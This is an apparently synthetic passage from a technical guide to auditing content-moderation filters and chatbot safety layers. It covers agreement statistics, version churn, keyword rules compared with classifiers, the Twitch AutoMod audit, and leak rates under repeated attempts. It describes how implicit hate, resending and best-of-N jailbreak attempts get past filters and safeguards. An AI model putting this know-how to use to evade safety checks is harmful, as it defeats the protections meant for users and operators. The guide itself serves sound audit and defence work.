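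Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more filters. For each message, the auditor calculates the share of pairs of filters that agree. If one filter of three flags a message, only one of the three pairs agrees. The average of these shares over all messages replaces the observed agreement in the formula. To get chance agreement, the auditor squares the share of all verdicts that are flags, squares the share that are not, and adds the two.

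Kappa depends on prevalence, which makes values from different samples hard to compare. Suppose two filters each catch 80% of violations and flag 2% of permitted messages, and their errors are independent. Their kappa is 0.63 on a test set in which half the messages are violations. On traffic in which 1% are violations, the same filters have a kappa of 0.22.

Neither raw agreement nor kappa shows which filter is wrong. The table below gives four sets of labels that all fit the same 10,000 verdicts, so agreement is 98% and kappa is 0.49 in every case.

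| Messages that break the policy | A's miss rate | B's miss rate | Joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 200 that A flagged | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| The 200 that B flagged | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| All 300 that either flagged, and 100 others | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| All 300 that either flagged, and 700 others | 80% | 80% | 70% |

The last column gives the joint-miss rate, the share of violating messages that every filter allows. If the filters' errors were independent, this rate would equal the product of their miss rates. It does in the third row, where each filter misses half of the violating messages and the joint-miss rate is 25%. In the fourth row, the product is 64% but the joint-miss rate is 70%, so the filters miss the same messages more often than they would if their errors were independent. Shared errors limit how much a second filter can reduce leaks. Two identical filters would have a kappa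 of 1, and the second would catch nothing that the first missed.

Joint misses are also the hardest errors to find. An auditor can label all 200 conflicting messages in this example in a day or two, but would have to sample from the 9,700 messages that neither filter flagged to find the joint misses.

Some disagreement arises because one filter is stricter than another. If that were the only cause, the stricter filter would flag everything the more lenient one flagged. *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (2026) compared services that tell advertisers which articles are unsafe to appear beside. IAS rated articles unsafe most often and Oracle least often, but Oracle rated 21 articles unsafe that IAS had rated safe. An operator can correct a difference in strictness by moving a threshold, but that would not make these two services agree.

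### Audits of several filters

In an early large comparison of this kind, *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023), Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues ran nine classifiers on three million YouTube comments about videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. They had trained eight of the classifiers themselves, all from the same underlying model but each on a different public dataset. They called the comparison a noise audit, the term Daniel Kahneman and colleagues use in their book *Noise* for a test of how much competent decision-makers differ on the same cases.

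Fleiss' kappa among the nine classifiers was 0.27 for comments on CNN's videos, 0.25 for Fox News and 0.22 for MSNBC. About 17.5% of the comments were flagged by exactly one classifier. A platform that blocked every comment flagged by at least one classifier would have removed more than half of them, while one that required all nine to agree would have removed only 0.03%. The low kappa partly reflects different policies, because the training datasets did not all define offensive speech in the same way.

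Gomez and colleagues trained 40 classifiers that differed only in the random seed, and kept the 35 whose accuracy was close enough to that of a widely used public classifier. On 34% of the texts, at least two of the 35 disagreed. Different policies can't explain these conflicts, since only the seed varied. Researchers call such conflicts between equally accurate models predictive multiplicity.

The 34% figure would be smaller with fewer models. Two of these models disagreed on an average of 8.3% of texts, which is a better estimate of the effect of retraining a model once. When any models disagreed on a text, the split was typically about 14% to 86%. The test sets also consisted largely of texts that researchers had chosen or written to be difficult, and the public classifier was right on only 58% to 83% of them, depending on the set. Ordinary traffic contains more easy messages, so it would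 probably produce fewer disagreements.

More recent classifiers still disagree. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) applied three of them to chatbot answers. Llama Guard flagged 14% of the answers, ShieldGemma 17% and WildGuard 20%. Although these shares are similar, many of the individual verdicts conflicted. Llama Guard and WildGuard had a kappa of 0.66, but the other two pairs reached only 0.47 and 0.48. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a kappa below 0.20 for most pairs of the four classifiers it tested. General-purpose language models also disagree. When *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) used them to label chatbot exchanges as safe or unsafe, any two models conflicted on 10% to 20% of the samples, even when they came from the same family.

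Fasching and Lelkes examined commercial systems. They built 958,500 hateful sentences by combining 125 target groups with stock phrases of abuse and, in most cases, a call to act. They added about 380,000 positive or neutral sentences. Because each phrase appears with every group, differences in score between groups can't come from the surrounding wording. However, sentences made from templates lack the hints and coded language of real abuse.

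Fasching and Lelkes also worked out the thresholds of two systems from their verdicts. Mistral's moderation service flagged sentences that scored above 0.629, and OpenAI's flagged those above about 0.40. The general-purpose models had no single threshold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o classified nearly every sentence containing certain slurs as hate speech, whatever score they gave it.

Some gaps were too wide for different thresholds to explain. For positive sentences about white nationalists and members of the Ku Klux Klan, Mistral's service gave scores above 0.99, while OpenAI's averaged 0.02 to 0.03. For positive sentences containing slurs against Black people, Claude gave scores of 0.855 to 0.998, while OpenAI's service gave scores of 0.018 to 0.142. In both cases, one system would flag most of the sentences and the other would allow most of them.

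It is less clear that either system was wrong. Fasching and Lelkes gave the models no definition of hate speech, to see which one each model applied. A platform's policy could reasonably treat a friendly sentence containing a slur as hateful or not. Their results date from early 2025. Newer models have since replaced several of the seven systems, and *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) reports that Google's Perspective API is expected to close.

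Image filters also disagree. In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) submitted the same 1,000 unaltered pornographic images to three commercial services. OpenAI's allowed 88, Amazon's 38 and Google's 15. OpenAI's and Google's services must have disagreed on at least 73 images, and at most 103. All three may have allowed as many as 15 of the same images, or none. Only OpenAI's service returns a single verdict, so Alecci and colleagues had to define one for the others. They counted an image as unsafe if Amazon's service returned any warning label, or if Google's rated at least one category "likely" or "very likely". Different cut-offs would have given different totals. The sample also contained no permitted images, so it can't show whether Google's service allowed the fewest because it is the most prone to false alarms.

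### Verdicts that change between versions

A user who tries again next month may face a different version of the filter. Predictive churn is the share of messages whose verdict changes when a new version replaces an old one. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an update that raises accuracy from 90% to 91%. At best, the new model corrects some old errors and makes no new ones, so churn is 1%. At worst, it corrects all the old errors, which were 10% of cases, and makes new errors on another 9%, so churn is 19%.

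Churn includes corrections, which an operator wants. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) therefore separates "negative flips", cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, from other churn. For evasion, the relevant negative flips are violating messages that the old version blocked and the new one allows.

Model updates can have large effects on moderation. *Watch Your Language* (2023) tested the March and June 2023 releases of GPT-3.5 on the same Reddit comments with the same prompts. Median recall fell from 0.63 to 0.40 while precision rose from 0.75 to 0.83, so the newer release let more violations through but raised fewer false alarms. A user whose comment was flagged by the first release would have had a fair chance of getting the same comment past the second.

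Companies do not announce every such change. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) repeatedly tested five models on the same Wikipedia content and found that the refusal rates of four changed over time. The fifth, OpenAI's moderation service, stayed constant between public updates. OpenAI had disclosed that GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1, but it had not disclosed the shifts within particular categories.

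An auditor can detect unannounced changes to a filter by sending it the same set of messages every week and comparing the verdicts. The auditor needs the flip rate as a baseline for each comparison, since a judge with a flip rate of 5% will appear to change about 5% of its verdicts even when nobody has updated it. An update may also change the flip rate. In Ayyagari's tests, moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered it from 5.2% to 3.6% on one benchmark and raised it from 12.2% to 14.7% on another.

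Operators can partly predict churn before an update by training several versions of a filter with different seeds and noting where they disagree. Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that the cases on which equally good models conflict often include most of those whose verdicts later change. Measuring this disagreement does not replace measuring churn directly, because the two measures capture distinct kinds of arbitrariness, according to *Exploring Predictive Arbitrariness as Unfairness via Predictive Multiplicity and Predictive Churn*.

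### Errors and reasonable disagreement

People disagree about borderline content too. Weerasooriya and colleagues had about 20 people of differing political leanings judge each of 2,310 comments. Among political groups, Democrats and independents agreed most, with a kappa of 0.43, which was higher than the agreement between any group and any classifier.

Language models tend to disagree about the same texts that people disagree about. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) used texts that three people had labelled. When two of those people disagreed about a text, language models matched the third person's label much less often and disagreed more with one another. This is probably because the text or the labelling instructions were ambiguous. But ambiguity can't explain the disagreements that Gomez and colleagues found on unanimously labelled texts.

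Some conflicts between filters are plainly errors. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* applied the social network Bluesky's policy using two models from the same family, Llama 4 and the safety classifier Llama Guard. The policy explicitly defined rude content, and Llama 4 followed the definition, but Llama Guard often marked targeted insults and profanity as safe. Both models had the same written policy, so Llama Guard failed to apply it, and a user could exploit that failure.

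To separate errors from reasonable disagreement, an auditor can have three reviewers independently label each conflicting message using the written policy, without seeing the filters' verdicts. Suppose the reviewers label the 200 messages on which filters A and B conflict. All three agree that 60 messages break the policy and that 80 do not, and they split on the other 60. One filter missed a clear violation in each of the first 60 cases, and one filter raised a clear false alarm in each of the 80. The 60 split cases mainly show that the policy is vague. The auditor should report the three groups separately. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement among Reddit moderators, warns that treating disputed cases like straightforward ones can hide a model's weaknesses.

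Three reviewers will sometimes agree by chance. If 80% of all possible reviewers would say that a message breaks the policy, three chosen at random will be unanimous about half the time. The groups of clear cases will therefore contain some borderline messages, but fewer if more reviewers judge each message.

When a policy is vague, two filters can reasonably give different verdicts on the same message, but a single filter should give identical messages the same verdict however the policy is read. If it doesn't, a user can get a borderline message through by resending it. The auditor should count a message that gets both verdicts from one filter as a flip, but should count it as leaked violating content only if reviewers agree that it broke the policy.

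## Comparing keyword rules with classifiers on matched messages

Agreement rates show how often two filters conflict, but not why. A keyword rule and a classifier conflict largely because the rule matches only the form of words, while the classifier estimates meaning from patterns in its training data. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of the "Make America Healthy Again" movement on Reddit, illustrates this difference. The word "shot" in its keyword list matched posts about both vaccines and guns. A classifier trained to sort the matches identified the relevant posts with 98% precision and 97% recall.

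A keyword rule's errors are easy to predict because it misses every violation that contains no listed word and blocks every permitted message that contains one. A classifier's errors depend on its training data, and a common one is to react to particular words, as a keyword rule does. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) suggests that this happens when models are trained to refuse harmful requests because words such as "exploit" appear so often in the harmful examples that the word alone usually predicts the right answer. The model learns this shortcut early, which leaves little training error from which it could learn to recognize intent.

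In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial services and found that these too often relied on words that name a group, such as "black". All five missed too much implied hate speech and blocked too many replies that argued against hate. An auditor therefore has to measure how much a filter's decisions depend on particular words, rather than infer it from the filter's type.

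### Four cells for each kind of message

Suppose reviewers label 300 messages as violating and another 300 as permitted, and the auditor runs a keyword rule and a classifier on all 600. These are the results for the violating messages:

| 300 violating messages | Classifier blocks | Classifier allows |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule blocks | 110 | 30 |
| Keyword rule allows | 70 | 90 |

The keyword rule misses 160 violations (53%) and the classifier misses 120 (40%). Both filters miss 90 (30%), whereas independent errors would produce a joint-miss rate of only 21%. The keyword rule is the worse filter, but it catches 30 violations that the classifier misses, so a system in which either filter can block a message misses 30% instead of 40%. Of the 210 violations that this system blocks, 100 trigger only one filter and would get through any part of the product that runs only the other.

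The permitted messages need their own table, because a filter that blocked everything would look perfect in the first one.

| 300 permitted messages | Classifier blocks | Classifier allows |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule blocks | 10 | 40 |
| Keyword rule allows | 15 | 235 |

Adding the keyword rule to the classifier raises the false alarm rate from 8% to 22%. In this sample, the rule wrongly blocks 40 more messages and catches 30 more violations. If only 1% of messages were violations, then for every 10,000 messages the rule would wrongly block about 1,320 more and catch ten more violations.

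*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compares two word lists, two older classifiers and three newer safety models on more than 300,000 sentences from public web pages, most of them unlabeled. Both lists and both older classifiers passed 257,210 of the sentences, but MD-Judge, one of the safety models, flagged 2,948 of these as toxic or demeaning. Some of the 2,948 may be sentences that all four older filters should have caught. Others are probably false alarms, since two annotators who reviewed a separate selection of 500 sentences would have kept 91% of what the safety models flagged. That selection deliberately included many disagreements, so the 91% does not measure the models' usual error rate.

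The safety models agreed more with one word list, of sexual terms, than with either older classifier. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was between 0.25 and 0.50 for that list. The models may have responded to the words themselves. But sentences containing those words are often about sex, which the models' policies restrict, so models that classified sentences by meaning could also have agreed with the list. Ordinary text can't separate these explanations because the words and the sexual meaning so often occur together.

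### Matched pairs

To separate them, an auditor can build pairs of messages that differ in only one respect. In some pairs the meaning stays fixed and only one version contains a listed word. In others, both versions contain the word but only one breaks the policy. A classifier might block these shares of each kind of message:

| | Listed word present | Listed word absent |
|---|---|---|
| Violating | 95% | 60% |
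| Permitted | 30% | 5% |

Adding the word raises the block rate by 35 percentage points for violating messages and by 25 for permitted ones. Changing the meaning from permitted to violating raises it by 65 points when the word is present and by 55 when it is absent. This classifier responds mainly to meaning, but it also relies heavily on the word. A pure keyword rule would block every message with the word (left-hand column) and none without it (right-hand column).

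It is hard to keep the meaning the same in both versions of a message, because an offensive word often makes a message worse. Reviewers who haven't seen the filter's verdicts should check that both versions deserve the same label and are about equally severe, and the auditor should drop the pairs that fail. The versions should also match in length and topic. The auditor has to submit each version more than once to measure how often the filter's verdict changes by chance.

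Developers use similar pairs to stop a classifier from relying on particular words. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an openly available classifier whose developers generated permitted messages with the same sensitive vocabulary as violating ones, so that vocabulary no longer predicted the label. Each permitted message took the viewpoint of a defender or scholar, named four to six real laws, cases or similar facts, and ended by stating that the content must not give operational detail. That ending would be a flaw in an audit, because a classifier could learn to recognise it and ignore the rest. Pairs used to train a classifier are also useless for testing it.

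With an LLM judge, an auditor can keep the whole message fixed and change the rule. Zhang and colleagues illustrate why measuring accuracy under each rule separately is not enough. A judge that ignores the rule and gives each message the same verdict both times can be right about two-thirds of the messages under each rule, but right under both rules for only one-third. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, judges often gave the same verdict under a rule about hostile intent and a rule about practical instructions, even when the rules called for different verdicts.

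### McNemar's test

In the table of violating messages, the classifier alone caught 70 and the keyword rule alone caught 30. These 100 messages are the discordant pairs, meaning pairs of verdicts that differ. If the two filters had the same underlying miss rate, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favour either filter. McNemar's test measures how far the split departs from even:

statistic = (70 − 30)² ÷ (70 + 30) = 16

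If the two filters were equally good, the statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and reach 16 about six times in 100,000. The classifier's lower miss rate is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance. For the permitted messages, the split of 40 to 15 gives a statistic of 11.4, so the keyword rule's higher false alarm rate is also unlikely to be due to chance.

The statistic does not measure how large the difference is. Here the miss rates differ by 40 messages in 300, or 13 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 7 to 20. The same split of 70 to 30 among 30,000 violating messages would also give a statistic of 16, but the miss rates would differ by only 0.13 points. A low statistic also does not mean that the filters agree, since a split of 50 to 50 gives zero even though the filters conflict on 100 messages.

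The calculation also works for one filter and two versions of each message. The auditor counts the pairs in which the filter blocked only the version with the listed word, and separately counts the pairs in which it blocked only the other version. The auditor must not choose pairs because the filter missed one of the versions, since random flips in the filter's decisions would then all count in the same direction.

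Statistical software offers several forms of McNemar's test, which can disagree when there are few discordant pairs. For a split of 14 to 5, the basic formula gives a p-value of 0.039, while the exact conditional test gives 0.064, above the usual 0.05 cut-off. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (2013) compared five forms in 9,595 scenarios. It advises against the exact conditional test and the "continuity correction" because both are too cautious, and recommends the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. The mid-p version gives 0.041 here, and its false positive rate never exceeded 5% in the scenarios tested. The basic formula's rate sometimes exceeded 5%, but never 5.4%.

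An auditor with nine filters could run McNemar's test on 36 pairs. Even if all nine were equally good, about two of the 36 tests would, on average, show a difference at the 5% level by chance. Demšar (2006) found that many machine learning papers drew conclusions from a grid of these tests without correcting for their number. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests.

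### The audit of Twitch's AutoMod

In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) varied both the words and the meaning of comments in an audit of Twitch, a live video site where viewers comment in a chat beside the stream. Twitch's AutoMod tool uses machine learning to hold back unwanted comments, and streamers choose how strict it is. The team created its own channels, which nobody else was watching. One automated account sent the comments, a second recorded those that appeared in the chat, and a third recorded those that AutoMod held back, with the reason displayed for each.

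They drew more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets and ran most tests with the hate-speech filters at their strictest setting. They sent about 300,000 messages between December 2024 and January 2025, including repeats and follow-up tests.

| Dataset | Source of the comments | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Hate communities on Twitter and their followers | 94% | 3% |
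| ToxiGen | Generated by the language model GPT-3 | 93% | 2% |
| SBIC | Social media posts | 81% | 9% |
| DynaHate | Written by trained annotators to fool classifiers | 59% | 41% |
| All four | | 78% | 16% |

AutoMod did worst on the two datasets in which the hate is mostly implied. A language model checked the misses in every dataset except the Implicit Hate Corpus and found no swear words in 90% of them. By contrast, 73% of the false alarms on DynaHate contained swear words. This suggests that AutoMod depends on offensive words, but the evidence has the same weakness as the web-page comparison, because words and meanings occurred together.

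Shukla and colleagues ran two experiments that tested AutoMod's dependence on particular words more directly. In the first, they took 110 hateful SBIC posts that contained no slurs and that AutoMod had missed, and replaced the neutral names of groups with slurs for the same groups. AutoMod blocked all 110. In the second, they asked GPT-4o to write ten sentences for each of 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs, using the phrase in an educational, empowering or otherwise harmless way. Twitch's guidelines allow such uses when the intent is clear, but AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the sentences at its middle setting and 98.5% at its strictest.

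The experiment with slurs also changed the messages' meaning, because a slur makes a hateful message worse. A filter that understood meaning might therefore also have blocked more of the new versions. But such a filter should have let the harmless sentences through. Twitch's filters blocked only 2% to 9% of the harmless messages in three of the four datasets, so the sensitive phrases probably caused most of the blocks on these sentences. Together, the two experiments are strong evidence that an offensive word is often enough to trigger AutoMod, and that hateful messages without one usually get through.

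AutoMod was also very consistent. Shukla and colleagues sent it 100 hateful messages, and it blocked 35. It blocked the same 35 when they resent the messages mixed with 100 harmless ones, and changing the order of the messages did not change any verdict. Resending a blocked message unchanged would therefore rarely have worked, but most of the hateful messages got through on the first attempt. Because AutoMod repeated the same errors, making its verdicts more consistent would have done almost nothing to stop those messages.

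This was a black-box audit, in which the auditors see verdicts but not the filter's code, training data or internal scores. It can't establish whether AutoMod uses a word list or a classifier that has learned to weight slurs heavily, since both could produce these results. It also can't give AutoMod's miss rate on real chat, because the datasets are not a random sample of Twitch chat. Since the team added slurs only to messages that AutoMod had missed, the experiment doesn't show how many of AutoMod's ordinary blocks depend on a slur.

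### Which layer blocked the message

Some of the test messages on Twitch neither appeared in the chat nor triggered AutoMod. Most of these contained particular slurs, so Shukla and colleagues suspect that an undocumented filter removed them before AutoMod saw them. They attribute 54.8% of cases to this filter for hate about sexuality and gender, but only 1.5% for misogyny. These are presumably shares of the blocked messages, since the filters together caught only 17.5% of the hate about sexuality and gender. An auditor who attributed every block to AutoMod would have overestimated how much of that hate it caught.

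Chatbots have a similar problem, because a request can fail at the provider's classifier for incoming requests, at the model itself, or at a filter on the finished reply. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, separated these layers for 7,664 prompts from public benchmarks. Stop reasons and error codes from the provider's interface identified classifier blocks. Two LLM judges from other companies read the replies, and Jordan counted a reply as a refusal when both labelled it one. The table shows the results for Anthropic's Opus 5 on three benchmarks.

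| Benchmark | Prompts | Blocked by the provider's classifier | Refused by the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench-Hard (harmless but alarming) | 1,319 | 17.4% | 6.2% | 23.6% |
| StrongREJECT (harmful) | 313 | 16.3% | 80.8% | 97.1% |
| HarmBench (harmful) | 191 | 34.6% | 59.7% | 94.3% |

The classifier blocked about the same share of the harmless OR-Bench-Hard prompts as of the harmful StrongREJECT prompts, so almost all of the difference in how the two sets were treated came from the model. The totals don't show this, because they combine the two and suggest a single system that separates harmful from harmless requests fairly well. The classifier may enforce a narrower policy and never have been meant to catch most of the harmful prompts, but that would not explain why it caused almost three quarters of the failures on OR-Bench-Hard. Retraining the model to refuse less would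 hardly have reduced those failures.

Pooling the layers also hides how often they contradict each other. On OR-Bench-Hard, the classifier allowed about 82 prompts that the model then refused. It blocked about 230 others, for which the model's own verdict is unknown. The layers therefore conflicted on between 6% of the prompts, if the model would have refused all those the classifier blocked, and 24%, if it would have answered them all. An operator can collect the missing verdicts by running every layer on a sample of messages and recording each verdict without acting on it, but outside auditors usually can't.

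The layers may also respond differently to retries. Jordan asked each model four more times to answer the harmless or controversial prompts it had refused. The share of these prompts that drew both refusals and answers ranged from 1.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 15.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These shares are rough because they depend heavily on how one counts replies that the judges disagreed about. The retest covered only the models' written refusals, so it didn't measure how often the classifiers' decisions change on a retry.

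Recognising a written refusal by its opening words is unreliable. Across all the prompts, that method put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, against 20.9% from the judges, because the model often opened with a refusal and then answered. For Opus 5, it gave 7.0%, against the judges' 11.5%. A system may also rewrite a flagged reply instead of withholding it. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested this option alongside ordinary blocking. A user who receives a rewritten reply still gets an answer, so an auditor who looks only for refusals will miss the intervention. Auditors therefore need to record what followed each flag as well as which layer raised it.

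### Sending test content to live services

An auditor who tests a live service has to send it messages that break its rules. Shukla and colleagues looked for a platform where they could do this without exposing other users, and found only Twitch and Reddit suitable among 43 large platforms. Their tests still broke Twitch's terms of service. They argue that the US court case *Sandvig v. Barr* protects such research, but auditors elsewhere can't assume that their own courts would agree. Shukla and colleagues also reported their findings to Twitch before publication, which gave it a chance to fix the problems. Auditors can also limit the risk by publishing block rates without the messages that got through. Jordan used the providers' official interfaces with the safety layers switched on, and withheld the models' replies to harmful prompts.

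The service may also react to the test. Twitch repeatedly banned the team's automated accounts, so the team had to create 30 developer accounts. Bans can bias an audit if they interrupt some kinds of message more than others, and a service may treat new accounts differently from established ones. An isolated channel has no other viewers to report a comment, so a test there covers the automated filter but not the whole moderation system. Results can also become outdated quickly. Eight of the nine model names that Jordan used did not refer to a fixed version, so the same test might give different results a month later.

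Auditors can study real posts and the labels a platform has already attached to them, without sending any messages themselves. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) did this for the social network Bluesky and found that the service had labelled only 6 of 27 harmful posts. That is a miss rate of 78%, but the sample is so small that the 95% interval runs from about 58% to 91%. The method also works only where labels are public and the posts remain visible, and auditors can't change one word while keeping the rest of a message fixed. They may also lack context. The study's annotators judged some labelled replies safe but could not read the surrounding conversation, so some of the service's apparent false alarms may have been correct.

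## Calculating how repeated attempts turn errors into leaks

A filter's miss rate is the share of violating requests that get through when each is sent once. Blocked users can try again, so an auditor also needs the leak rate within k attempts, which is the share that get through at least once in k tries. The leak rate depends on the miss rate and on whether the filter misses the same requests each time.

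### Independent attempts

Suppose every violating request has the same probability p of getting through on each attempt, whatever happened on earlier ones. The filter blocks it once with probability 1 − p, and k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The rest get through at least once:

leak rate within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With a miss rate of 5% and ten attempts, the leak rate is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. After 100 attempts it is 99.4%.

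This usually overstates the leak, because some requests are much easier to get through than others. If each request has its own p, the formula still holds for that request, and the leak rate for the whole set is an average:

leak rate within k attempts = 1 − average of (1 − p)^k

For blind retries, the miss rate limits the share of requests that can leak within a given number of attempts. This share can't be lower than the miss rate, since further attempts never undo a leak. It is highest when all requests are equally likely to get through, because otherwise the easy ones leak early and only the harder ones remain. A filter with a 5% miss rate therefore leaks between 5% and 40% of requests within ten attempts.

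### When some requests are easier than others

The beta distribution is a common way to describe the spread of p. With parameters α and β, its density at p is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1), and its mean is α ÷ (α + β). With α = 0.05 and β = 0.95, the mean is 5%, but few requests are near it. About 79% have less than a 1% chance of getting through on each attempt, and about 4% have more than a 50% chance.

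Each block is evidence that a request is one of the hard ones. By Bayes' rule, the requests still blocked after k − 1 attempts have a beta distribution with the same α and with β increased by k − 1. Its mean gives their success rate on the next attempt:

success rate at attempt k = α ÷ (α + β + k − 1)

In the example α + β = 1, so the chance that attempt k gets through after all earlier attempts were blocked is 0.05/k. This chance falls from 5% on the first attempt to 2.5% on the second and 0.5% on the tenth. The share still blocked after ten attempts is (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.05/2) × … × (1 − 0.05/10), or 86.2%, so the leak rate is 13.8%.

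The table compares this filter with one that never changes its verdict and one whose verdicts are independent on every attempt.

| Filter | Miss rate | Flip rate on violating requests | Leak within 2 attempts | Leak within 10 | Leak within 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts never change | 5% | 0% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Beta(0.05, 0.95) | 5% | 4.75% | 7.4% | 14% | 23% |
| Independent verdicts | 5% | 9.5% | 9.75% | 40% | 99.4% |

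The single-attempt error rate therefore does not determine the leak rate, and a filter with a lower error rate can leak more when users retry. A filter that always misses the same 10% of requests leaks five times as many on the first attempt as one that misses a random 2% each time. By the sixth attempt, the second filter has leaked 11.4% of requests, while the first has still leaked 10%.

When a user sends a request twice, on average half of the flips in the filter's decision are from "allow" to "block" and half are from "block" to "allow". Only the second kind adds a leak, because the first is already counted in the miss rate. The leak rate within two attempts is therefore the miss rate plus half the flip rate. This calculation requires the flip rate on violating requests, which may differ from the rate on all messages.

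An auditor can also use the miss rate, m, and the flip rate to fit a beta distribution. If verdicts were independent, the flip rate would be 2m(1 − m). The measured flip rate divided by this figure equals (α + β) ÷ (α + β + 1). In the example, the ratio is 4.75 ÷ 9.5, or one half, so α + β = 1.

The fit depends on the assumption that the spread has a beta shape. Suppose instead that 9.5% of requests have a 52.5% chance of getting through on each attempt and the filter always blocks the rest. The miss rate is again 5% and the flip rate 4.75%, but the leak rate within ten attempts is 9.5% instead of 14%, and more attempts don't raise it.

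All these figures assume that every blocked user keeps trying. If only a fifth did, and their requests were no different from other blocked users' requests, the leak rate within ten attempts would be about 7% for the beta filter and 12% for the filter with independent verdicts.

### What repeated sampling of chatbots has found

Researchers who test chatbots have measured this kind of growth over hundreds or thousands of attempts. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) analyzed records of repeated attempts to get several chatbots to answer 159 harmful requests. For any single request, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula for a fixed p predicts. The average of this chance over all requests fell much more slowly, following a power law.

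Under a power law, each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the blocked share by the same factor. In the beta example that factor is 10^−0.05, or 0.89, so the blocked share falls from 86% after ten attempts to 77% after 100 and 69% after 1,000. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a power law appears only when enough requests have success rates close to zero. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), which studies repeated attempts at solving problems, likewise finds that the distribution of success rates near zero determines the curve after many attempts. Llama 3 8B, one of the models in the chatbot records, had no such group of very hard requests. Every request eventually got through, and the blocked share fell faster than any power law.

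The very hard requests also make leaks difficult to predict. A request with a 0.2% chance of getting through on each attempt has an 82% chance of failing 100 times in a row, but an 86% chance of getting through at least once in 1,000 attempts. An auditor who sees no successes in 100 attempts and sets p to zero will predict that the request never gets through.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid this by fitting a beta distribution to all the requests together. They count each request's successes and choose the α and β that make the whole set of counts most likely. They then extrapolate from the share still blocked after n attempts to the share after a larger number, N:

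share blocked after N = share blocked after n × (n/N)^α

Feng and colleagues tested the beta method on 12 combinations of attack method, chatbot and judge, with 159 harmful requests in each. No attempt used the results of earlier ones, so these were blind retries. Using 100 attempts per request, the beta method predicted the leak rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Putting each request's observed success rate into the single-request formula gave an average error of 12 points, and where it was wrong, it predicted too few leaks. With 40 requests instead of 159, the beta method's error rose to 2.9 points.

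They also found a reversal like the one between the two filters above. One attack method succeeded less often than another on the first attempt but more often within 15 attempts. On most of the 12 combinations, more than 85% of the requests got through within 1,000 attempts. These results support using the beta model to extrapolate from a short test. They don't measure the leak rate of an ordinary content filter, because the attempts used methods designed to defeat a chatbot's safeguards.

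Labelling errors also accumulate over attempts. If a judge wrongly marks 0.5% of harmless replies as leaks, then after 100 attempts per request it will have wrongly flagged 39% of the requests that never leaked. In one of Feng and colleagues' comparisons, which used the same attack method and chatbot, the leak rate within 1,000 attempts was 98% according to one judge and 88% according to another. An auditor should therefore check the first apparent success in each series by hand, and continue the series if it is a false alarm.

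### Reading the success rate by attempt

The success rate at each attempt, among requests still blocked, can help show whether users learn from earlier verdicts. If each request has a fixed probability p of passing on any attempt, and every user keeps retrying without learning from the verdicts, this rate cannot rise. It stays level if p is the same for all requests. Otherwise it falls, because requests with a higher p tend to pass sooner and drop out. A rising rate therefore suggests that users are adapting their retries.

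A falling curve doesn't rule out adaptive retry, because learning may only partly offset the growing share of hard requests. Suppose 5% of first attempts and 4% of second attempts succeed. The curve falls, but blind retries in the beta example would have succeeded only 2.5% of the time. So the right comparison is with the curve for blind retries of the same requests. An auditor can measure part of this baseline by resending the blocked requests unchanged. Users who reword a request without learning anything from the verdict may also succeed more often than these unchanged retries, since each new wording may have a different chance of getting through.

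The curve can also rise for other reasons, most importantly because persistent users differ from those who quit. Suppose 1,000 casual users send requests with a 2% chance of success on each attempt and give up after two failures, while 1,000 persistent users send requests with an 8% chance and keep going. The combined success rate is 5.0% on the first attempt, 4.9% on the second and 8% on the third. It rises on the third attempt because only persistent users remain, even though no user has learned anything and no request has become easier to get through. To check for this, the auditor can resubmit the abandoned requests and see whether they were harder to get through.

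The later messages may also be milder. A user who removes the violating part of a request and then gets it through has complied with the policy, so reviewers have to label both the message that succeeded and the one the filter blocked. Or the filter may have changed between attempts, because the operator updated it or the user switched to a part of the product with different settings.

A falling curve can also have more than one explanation. Researchers have long used the beta model to study how many months couples take to conceive, where the success rate also declines over time. *The q-beta-geometric distribution as a model for fecundability* (2001) points out that such a decline can reflect either a change over time or differences between couples. With a filter, the success rate of repeated attempts may fall because only hard requests remain, or because the service becomes stricter with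 users it has already blocked. Repeating the same requests from fresh test accounts can separate these two causes, because hard requests will still be hard there.

### Why two filters miss the same messages

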